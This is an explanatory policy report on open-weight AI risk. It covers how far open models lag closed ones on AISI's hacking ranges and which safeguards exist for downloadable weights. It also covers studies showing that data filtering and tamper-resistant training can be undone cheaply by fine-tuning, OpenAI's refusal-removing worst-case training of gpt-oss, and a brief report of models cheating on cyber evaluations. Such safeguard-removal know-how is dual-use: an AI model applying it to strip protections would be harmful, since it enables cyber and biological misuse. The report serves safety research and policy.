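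Moonshot made this progress by further training a model whose weights it had already published. Anyone else with enough computing power and skill could have trained those weights further. A test on the day of release may therefore understate what people will eventually be able to do with published weights.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also gives an estimate from outside government, using an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on that index, scored about where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. This gap is near the top of AISI's range, though the model and tests were different.

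### When an open model might beat Zero Energy

By late 2026 the leading closed models had moved well beyond The Last Ones. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, whose builders left a route for models to find, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in and follows many practices that security professionals recommend.

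Two OpenAI models broke into the cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

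The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The NCSC still considered the result serious enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) for British organisations.

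Both models are closed, so the question for the debate about open release is when an open-weight model will match them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Adding the lags that researchers have measured gives these dates:

| Lag applied | Where the lag comes from | An open model would match GPT-6 Astra in |
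|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5 | January to February 2027 |
| 4 to 7 months | AISI's July 2026 study | January to April 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's index | March to April 2027 |
| 6 to 10 months | AISI's tests of open models from 2025 | March to July 2027 |

Counting the July lag from OpenAI's mid-November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that open models would catch up between mid-March and mid-June 2027. But GPT-6 Astra could already beat the cyber range, so its release date is the better starting point.

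Much of the preparation window had passed before the public knew about the result. AISI published it on 1 December, almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. An organisation that began preparing that day would have had between one and four months left of the 4 to 7 month window. Defenders without access to the best closed models would have had to prepare without the tools that are supposed to make that time valuable.

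These dates are an illustration, not a forecast. In July AISI cautioned that its result was "not predictive" of whether open models would reproduce the latest jumps in closed ones. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. A lag measured against the earlier models can't show whether open developers will match those advances equally fast, or at all.

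That question now has an answer for one generation, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released after the spring advances, roughly on schedule. The Astra models are another large advance, and the July caution applies to them as it did to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, and the Astra models beat it every time. AISI said in December that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 had completed its hardest range, apparently Zero Energy, which it had described that way a week earlier. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, on which the leading American models had averaged 76.2 per cent in July.

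The lag also depends on decisions that no test can measure. AISI lists as factors the computing power and data needed to train a leading model, whether open developers can get that computing power, and whether they keep publishing their models. Tighter controls on chip exports could lengthen the lag. It could also lengthen if Moonshot or Z.AI decided to keep its best model closed, because the lag would then be measured from the next strongest open model.

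### Weaknesses in the measurements

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has active defenders. Real companies often have staff and software that look for intruders, and an attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access. Without defenders, every model looks more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company. The gap between open and closed models is also harder to interpret, because it may be larger or smaller for avoiding detection than for the rest of an attack, and AISI's published comparisons can't settle which.

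AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. In July it said the results on its other ranges were broadly consistent with those on The Last Ones, and by December it had three new ranges. Still, the upper end of the 4 to 7 month estimate depends on a handful of simulated networks. The lower end is better supported, but the narrow tasks behind it leave out much of what makes an attack succeed, such as keeping to a plan over many hours.

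It is hard to say which figure is more accurate because AISI does not know why open models stall on long attacks. They may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or they may lose track of long tasks. A lack of hacking skill would probably take specialised training to fix, but developers may fix the trouble with long tasks without trying to improve hacking, because businesses want models that can complete them. Moonshot says it improved Kimi K3.1 Pro's long-horizon coding through large-scale training, and the model's results on the new ranges fit the second explanation but do not prove it.

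AISI also says it did not tailor its setup to the open models and probably underestimated their maximum ability slightly. A determined user could get more out of them, including by fine-tuning the weights for hacking. The true gap may therefore be somewhat shorter than the published one.

Limits on computing power can also distort comparisons. AISI found in separate work that raising them changes how capable models appear and how fast the leading ones seem to improve. In the July study, it checked for this by running all 96 narrow tasks with 50 million tokens each, 20 times the usual limit. The open models still matched the same closed ones, so the lag on narrow tasks does not seem to come from the limit. Cheating is harder to rule out. In July AISI also reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which can give a model a score that does not reflect its skill. If open and closed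 models cheat at different rates, the measured gap will be wrong, and nobody can tell from the scores alone whether it is too large or too small.

The evidence for Kimi K3 was narrower still. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one component of one browser. Because AISI tested only hacking, it warns against drawing conclusions about any other ability from these lags.

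## Safeguards for models that anyone can download

Defenders would need less of a head start if developers could make a model safe before publishing its weights. In August 2025 AISI described the measures available for this and said that none offers a hard guarantee, though several together can reduce the risk. It considered data filtering and full-access audits to be among the most important. Filtering removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and full-access audits let testers modify the model. This was the best guess of technical researchers on AISI's Safeguards team, who said that future research could change it. Later work suggests that filtering is much easier to undo than the first results indicated.

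### AISI's toolkit

AISI sorts the measures into three groups. Model-based measures shape the model itself, added measures are separate tools or labels that come with it, and procedural measures concern how the developer tests and releases it.

| Group | Measure | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Data filtering | Keeps hazardous knowledge out of the model | Filters make mistakes, and users can teach the model what it missed |
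| Model-based | Tamper-resistant training | Trains a finished model to hold on to its safeguards | A few dozen training examples can undo current methods in minutes |
| Model-based | Model provenance | Marks the weights or traces a copy to its original | Users can get round it with some effort |
| Added | Content provenance | Labels text and images as made by AI | Users can remove the labels |
| Added | Filters and monitoring | Blocks harmful requests and answers | Users can switch them off |
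| Procedural | Full-access audits | Estimates the worst a modified model could do | Measures the risk without reducing it |
| Procedural | Documentation | Helps researchers understand the model and its effects | Does not prevent misuse |
| Procedural | Staged release | Widens access gradually while the developer watches for harm | Control ends once the weights are public |
| Procedural | Identity checks | Limits access to users the developer knows something about | Works only while the developer controls access |
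| Procedural | Withdrawal and replacement | Slows the spread and offers a safer version | Existing copies keep working |
| Procedural | Not releasing the weights | Prevents many of the risks of open release | Gives up the benefits as well |

Tamper resistance is the amount of money, data and skill that someone with a model's weights needs to undo a safeguard. Attempts to add it to a finished model have a poor record. The inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best fail after several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. These safeguards probably fail because training a finished model mostly suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so a little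 more training restores it.

Provenance marks help investigators even though people can get round them. Researchers can also work out which models descend from which using the weights alone. AISI thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt these methods. Labels on a model's output are easier to lose. Tse and colleagues point out that a hosted service can mark everything it produces, but someone running the model locally can leave the marking out.

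Filters that come with an open-weight model won't stop a determined user, but AISI still considers them useful. They can prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users, and they give companies building products on the model a ready-made safeguard.

### The Deep Ignorance study

If developers cannot reliably make a model forget something, they can try to keep it out of the training data. Researchers from the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text, using the full dataset for some and filtered versions for others. They filtered out dual-use biology as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

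Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for words on a list, which another language model had compiled from scientific papers on the subject. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these words to be flagged and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples checked whether the remaining documents actually dealt with the unwanted topics. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the main model.

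For most of the training, the researchers used the word list alone, which removed about 8 per cent of documents. In a shorter final phase with more specialised text, they compared the word list alone, which removed 9 per cent of documents, with both stages of the filter together, which removed 5 per cent.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

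The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of related scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of the missing material but stayed well below the unfiltered one. The team also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful topics. Circuit breaking had worked about as well as filtering before the attack, but it failed much sooner. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, but did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics. AISI said filtering could be "over 10x more effective" than defences added after training.

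Filtering failed when the prompt contained the relevant text. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model the matching abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still reason about a passage on a subject missing from their training data. Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, so the two defences complement each other. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the text supplied.

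The team also tried teaching models false information about the subject. This added no clear protection and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

These results concern factual recall in fairly weak models. They don't show whether filtering would stop a stronger model from helping with the practical stages of a biological attack. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, the fine-tuning tests also give only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover, because someone else might find a better attack.

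### What it costs to undo filtering

The early publicity went further than the evidence. In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper described 10,000 training steps as not very much in absolute terms, and noted that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

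In October 2026 a group that included several AISI researchers put a price on it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that reversing the safeguard in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100. Most of their study concerns protein models, in which they found filtering similarly cheap to undo. The arithmetic for the language model starts from the time that O'Brien and colleagues reported for four fine-tuning runs, 17 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs):

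- 2 GPUs × 17 hours = 34 GPU-hours for four runs
- 34 ÷ 4 = 8.5 GPU-hours for an average run, or close to 10 for a run that adjusts all the weights
- 10 GPU-hours × $5 an hour = $50

The $50 estimate covers only computing. Maiwald and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and they note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. They also assume that 10,000 steps are enough to recover everything the model had missed, although O'Brien and colleagues observed only a partial recovery. So $50 is the price of the attack in the study, and nobody has measured the price of a full recovery. An attack ten times as long would still cost only about $500.

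Filtering can be more than ten times as resistant as other defences and still cost less than $100 to undo, because the other defences cost almost nothing to undo. At $50 for 10,000 steps, each step costs half a cent. The table applies that price to round numbers of steps for each kind of defence:

| Defence | Steps to undo or weaken it | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker methods added after training | 50 | $0.25 |
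| Stronger methods added after training | 500 | $2.50 |
| Data filtering | 10,000 | $50 |

The attack takes little compute because the attacker does not have to repeat the model's original training, which used about 1,800 times as much text as the attack. The filtered model can already read, reason and answer questions, including many about ordinary biology, and lacks only a small body of specialist knowledge.

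For an attacker, data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The WMDP collection of documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that gathering good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. These difficulties would stop many amateurs, but probably not a state or a well-funded group, and they protect a model only until one person succeeds and posts the altered copy. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier the data is.

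An attacker can avoid fine-tuning altogether by supplying text in the prompt. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played down this weakness because an attacker who could search for the text could read it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026), the study's lead author, has since withdrawn that argument in a post on the forum LessWrong. O'Brien now thinks it relied too much on the chatbots of mid-2025 and underestimated how much later models would help people who already have the information. O'Brien also calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the original paper painted "a too rosy picture". It is unclear how much missing knowledge slows a model that can search the web. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models.

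### Filtering in larger models

One argument for filtering is that it seems to work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method cut individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a useful article could stay in the training data without its medical passages. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power, and both effects grew with model size. The filtered models could also still learn to refuse medical questions, which had been a worry because a model might need to understand a subject to recognise it.

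The same experiments suggest that filtering's advantage is not always "over ten times". Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In their largest models, undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing unlearning. Undoing a document filter, the type used in Deep Ignorance, took only 1.5 times as much. The two studies removed different subjects, compared filtering with different defences and stopped their attacks at different points, so neither figure disproves the other. A government that wants to set a standard for tamper resistance would first have to choose one test and apply it to every model.

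A more active approach is to push the model away from the unwanted subject throughout its training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical documents and then used some of them at regular intervals to make the model worse at medicine. At about 1 billion parameters, attackers needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this, against 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is less than 1 per cent of what the Deep Ignorance attack used, and by the same arithmetic the attack would cost about five cents on a model of this size. By the end of the longest attack, the method also no longer outperformed token filtering on medical exam questions.

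The models that worry officials are far larger than those in Deep Ignorance. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is more than 400 times their size. Evidence from leading developers is limited and mixed. Anthropic found in 2025 that filtering reduced harmful knowledge without damaging useful abilities, but Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering did not work on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to explain the difference.

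Moonshot removed material related to cyber security from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the simulated tasks on which it practised. By the company's own figures, this modestly reduced the model's hacking ability. It scored 81 per cent on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). It still did better than the previous Kimi model, and O'Brien considers the reduction weak.

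Filtering training data may work poorly against hacking. Specialist biology depends on facts from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove without much loss. But finding a security flaw takes the same skills as fixing one or writing good software, which developers want their models to have. Casper and colleagues list such overlapping abilities as an unsolved problem. If Moonshot's result is typical, filtering, one of AISI's two preferred measures, is least effective against hacking, where AISI has the strongest evidence of danger.

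### Putting hazardous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also disadvantages honest users, because filters discard useful text along with hazardous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Deep Ignorance classifier could catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but that more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A looser filter would keep more useful text but also let more hazardous text through.

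Shilov and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, reserved a small part of a model for one subject and trained the model so that documents labelled as belonging to that subject changed only that part. They then deleted it. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. It also coped better with labelling mistakes, because once the reserved part has started to specialise, it tends to absorb unlabelled documents on the same subject too. The method needed about 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability.

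*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers built separate modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as training a new model on filtered data. A developer could produce five versions of a model from a single training run, at a fifth of the cost of filtering the data five ways. When the researchers removed half the labels, the filtered model did as well on the subjects it was meant to lack as an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent of its training. The modular model did as well as one that had completed 60 per cent.

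A developer could openly release a model without its hazardous modules and keep the complete version for users it has checked. Medical researchers and security teams who pass the checks could still use the removed capabilities, which partly addresses the complaint that safeguards hurt legitimate users.

The method does not make the published copy much harder to tamper with. In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 to 92 million for filtering and 13 million for unlearning. Roland and colleagues tested their models against only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning and expect that a larger attack would recover some of the lost ability. They have not tried the method at the scale of leading models or checked whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Subjects that overlap heavily may also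 be impossible to separate, so the difficulty with hacking remains.

### Audits and staged release

No safeguard in a model's weights is secure against further training, so a developer needs to know what the model could do without its safeguards. Ordinary question-and-answer tests can't establish this. In a full-access audit, testers fine-tune the model and look for the worst result. AISI calls such an audit a crucial step before open release, but few developers seem to take it. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

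Even a thorough audit can miss ways to make a model dangerous. Most research on tampering concentrates on fine-tuning, but there are many other ways to alter a model, and a defence that survives one can fail against another. Trying every combination would take too much computing power, and researchers have not agreed on a standard set. One successful attack is enough to show that the danger exists, so it is more informative than a good result, which means only that the testers failed to make the model dangerous with the methods and budget they had.

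An audit reduces risk only if its findings can still affect the release. Staged release is meant to provide time for this, but Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, as promised, only four days after AISI and its American counterpart published their joint assessment, according to Forkast. That left little time to change the model, and there is no public sign that the findings about its weak safeguards affected the release. Moonshot had some reason to go ahead, since the assessment placed Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models. The institutes also could not run all their usual tests, so the exercise appears to have fallen short of a full-access audit.

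A developer could make the intermediate stage last longer by giving users part of a model. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to do this, none of which amounts to open release, because users could not run the whole model independently:

- The developer keeps some layers of the model on its own servers, and users run the rest. Constant communication between the two makes the model slower, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.
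- The model runs only on approved, secure hardware, which many smaller organisations could not afford.
- Users receive an encrypted model that works only on requests the developer has encrypted for it. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more.

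## Tests of open models in biology

AISI can measure a model's hacking ability directly by letting it attack a simulated network. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test in biology, so researchers use stand-ins such as exam questions, predictions about proteins and harmless laboratory exercises. They assess two kinds of open model. Language models could advise someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Biological models, which learn from protein or genome sequences rather than mainly from text, could help a specialist design a more dangerous weapon. So far, researchers have learned more from these tests about how easily people can undo the safeguards than about how much harm the models could do.

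### How biological models differ from chatbots

A biological model typically takes in a string of letters representing a protein or a stretch of DNA and produces a score, a predicted shape or a new sequence. Users need training to know what to ask for and what to do with the result. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that some of these tools may not make it any easier for amateurs to build weapons, but could make deadlier attacks possible.

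Most biological models are also small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogued 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some leading language models. Most had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion. The largest training runs for biology-specific models used roughly a hundredth of the compute used for a leading language model. Universities can afford to build models of this size, and they build most of them. Rules that apply only above a training compute threshold would therefore miss nearly all of these models. GovAI also questions whether compute is a good guide to what a biological model can do, and Epoch AI thinks that progress depends more on data.

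Developers usually publish at least part of their work. In Epoch AI's catalogue, 58 per cent of models came with code for running them, 46 per cent with their training data and 23 per cent with their weights. Only 3.8 per cent were available solely through an API. The figure for weights is lower than the field's reputation for openness suggests, but withholding weights protects a small model less than a large one, because anyone with the training code and data can rebuild a small model at modest cost.

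The United States and China produce most biological models, followed by the UK, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Middle powers have more influence over these models than over chatbots because some of the developers work in their universities.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, reports that AI agents built on language models can already choose and operate several biological tools in early tests. Such agents may reduce the expertise a user needs, which could open biological models to non-specialists. They may also help people restore abilities that a developer deliberately filtered out of a model.

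### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025 RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains how the team arrived at its ratings:

1. The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments.
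2. It gathered 1,131 tools from 76 countries. A literature search produced 890 of them, experts suggested 196, and targeted searches added 45.
3. It identified 367 tools that might be at the leading edge, then cut these to 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses.
4. It rated the 57 for abilities that someone could misuse and for maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

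RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that 61.5 per cent of the high-concern tools were fully open source, which works out at eight of the 13.

That share partly reflects the scoring, which counts availability, so an open tool will tend to rank above a restricted one with the same abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a finding from the same index that is a better guide to developers' behaviour. A tool's potential for misuse had no correlation with how accessible it was, so developers were apparently not keeping the more dangerous tools more closed.

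A Red rating is a reason to test a tool, not a measure of the harm it could do. Zakaria lists urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools among the project's recommendations. Outsiders can't check the ratings because the index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) believe this was deliberate, to avoid giving would-be attackers a list. They add that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action, and that the UK ranked third among the countries contributing to the index.

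Few biological tools have safeguards. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2 per cent of its 1,196 models, and for 1.4 per cent when it excluded the leading language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a separate survey of 375 tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguard. These figures overstate the problem, because many biological tools pose little danger and need no safeguard. The share of dangerous tools with safeguards would be more useful, but the public can't calculate it because Epoch AI withholds the safeguard entries in its database. The lack of testing is more worrying. Only 2.3 per cent of models had a documented test for risky abilities, and without tests developers may not know which models need safeguards.

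A fixed list also dates quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a follow-up, the Risk Index Observatory, which Zakaria presented in January 2026. It is meant to find and assess new tools continuously, using software for the first screening and experts to review the results. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get the detailed assessments. Developers will also have a calculator that estimates their own model's risk and suggests voluntary safeguards, though a good result will not certify that the model is safe.

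### Filtering viruses out of protein models

The most common safeguard for open biological models is to leave certain viruses out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, ran the most careful test of this approach so far. They trained their own versions of ESM-2, a family of protein models that other developers often build on, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

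At each size, the researchers trained one model on the full dataset of about 50 million protein sequences and others on filtered versions. One filter removed all viral proteins, or 0.9 per cent of the sequences. A broader filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, for a total of 4.8 per cent. The researchers could therefore attribute differences between a filtered model and the unfiltered model of the same size to the missing data.

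In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. Each model ranked small changes to a protein by their predicted effect on its stability or function. The researchers then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare that ranking with one based on laboratory measurements. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

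Removing all viral proteins lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's correlation by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. The correlation fell by 0.068 in the 650-million-parameter model and did not fall significantly in smaller models. On 186 sets of non-viral measurements, performance hardly changed at any model size.

Filtering prevented most of the improvement on viral proteins that came with larger model size. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

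The loss varied widely between viruses around the average of 0.124. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for six of the 31 sets, and the correlation on those fell by an average of 0.342. That is more than half of the total loss (6 × 0.342 = 2.05, out of 31 × 0.124 = 3.84). Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. The unfiltered models were best at modelling retroviruses, so performance there had further to fall. Leaving out the data changes little for viruses that a model would handle poorly anyway.

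### What it costs to restore the missing knowledge

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had filtered out. They counted a model as recovered when it did as well as its unfiltered counterpart. In the largest model, language modelling took the most training to restore. For proteins, this means predicting a hidden part of a sequence from the rest. The model was still behind after 3,000 training steps but had caught up by the next measurement, at 5,000.

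Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a token here is one building block of a protein. With 262,144 tokens per step, the cost of computing works out as follows:

- 3,000 steps × 262,144 tokens = 786 million tokens
- 6 × 3 billion parameters × 786 million tokens ≈ 14 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 14 exaFLOPs
- The same sum for 5,000 steps gives about 24 exaFLOPs.
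- An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do up to 989 × 10¹² operations a second. At 34 per cent of that speed, it does about 1.21 exaFLOPs an hour.
- 14 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 12 hours, and 24 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 20 hours
- At $4 an hour, the cost is about $47 to $79, allowing for rounding.

The 34 per cent is a cautious assumption, since Meta achieved 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its Llama 3 models. Restoring the ability to predict mutation effects, which is closer to what a misuser might want, cost less. Applying the same conversion to the study's other results gives these prices:

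| Model size | Language modelling | Mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The attack costs more on larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones, though few existing biological models are that large. The data needed is also easier to get than for the similar attack on the Deep Ignorance language models, because most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases. For the Deep Ignorance attack, suitable text may cost far more than the computing.

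The results are also somewhat encouraging for defenders. When the researchers removed data on only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families, and data on the other families did not make up for the loss. Restoring an ability therefore requires data on the relevant family, which is the basis for proposals to control access to the most sensitive data.

The study has several weaknesses. The researchers trained each model only once because training is expensive, so chance may explain some differences between model sizes. They stopped at 150,000 steps, against 500,000 for the original ESM-2, while the effect of filtering was still growing, so fully trained models might lose more capability. ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, and filtering may remove more capability from a stronger model. The cost of recovery could be lower than the published figure,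 because the team tried only one type of attack. No one has worked out how a change in rank correlation translates into danger.

### The Evo 2 study

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is an open-weight model trained on the genomes of many forms of life. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this exclusion worked as a safeguard in a version with 7 billion parameters.

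Before fine-tuning, the model's predictions of mutation effects in human viruses had an average correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements, which is close to guessing. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.164, approaching that of ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data. The fine-tuning took 28.9 hours on an H100, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour.

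Wei and colleagues also found signs that the filter had not kept out everything useful about viruses. They left the model unchanged and trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to read predictions from its internal activity. The probe reached 0.159 on a similar test. Part of that score came from the probe's training, which included some laboratory results. The same method scored about two thirds as high when applied to a Llama language model that had never been trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2 had learned something useful about viruses from other organisms, but this accounts for only part of the 0.159.

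Fine-tuning transferred well between closely related viruses. When the researchers held one species out of the fine-tuning data, the model learned to handle it within 50 steps of training on its relatives. Transfer to a more distant group was much weaker, and in one case the model showed no significant improvement after 2,000 steps. This fits the AISI and Oxford result, and suggests that a filter has to remove whole groups of viruses to have any effect.

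Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has trained an unfiltered version of Evo 2, so earlier work on the model leaves unclear how much ability the filter removed and therefore how much of it fine-tuning restored. They address this problem for ESM-2 by training matching unfiltered versions for comparison.

Wei and colleagues call Evo 2's current abilities limited and say that people could not readily exploit them for harm. CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a Princeton technology policy centre's summary of the study, describes a correlation of around 0.2 as "far too low for reliable malicious use". The correlation of 0.164 supports this, because it means the model's ranking accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the measured ranking.

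A model that scores poorly on one task may still be useful for others. According to Chan and colleagues, scientists used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Those viruses are harmless to people, and no published study has produced a working human pathogen from an AI design.

The Evo 2 result also looks less alarming in terms of marginal risk, because a misuser who spent $116 on fine-tuning would get predictions about as good as those of ESM-2, an unfiltered model that anyone can download. Filtering a new model reduces risk only if the model would otherwise be better at the task than unfiltered models already available. The case for restricting biological models is therefore strongest for future models that clearly surpass today's.

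### The worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert knowledge of AI and millions of dollars' worth of computing power.

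OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero without damaging its general ability. It then trained the model to use a web browser while answering biology questions and finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI tested the retrained model on unwritten laboratory know-how, open-ended questions about biological threats, and problems with experiments. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests.

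The altered gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model was better than human experts at the open-ended questions but worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

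The model was generally the strongest open model in the comparison, but on most tests another open model came close. On SecureBio's tests it scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

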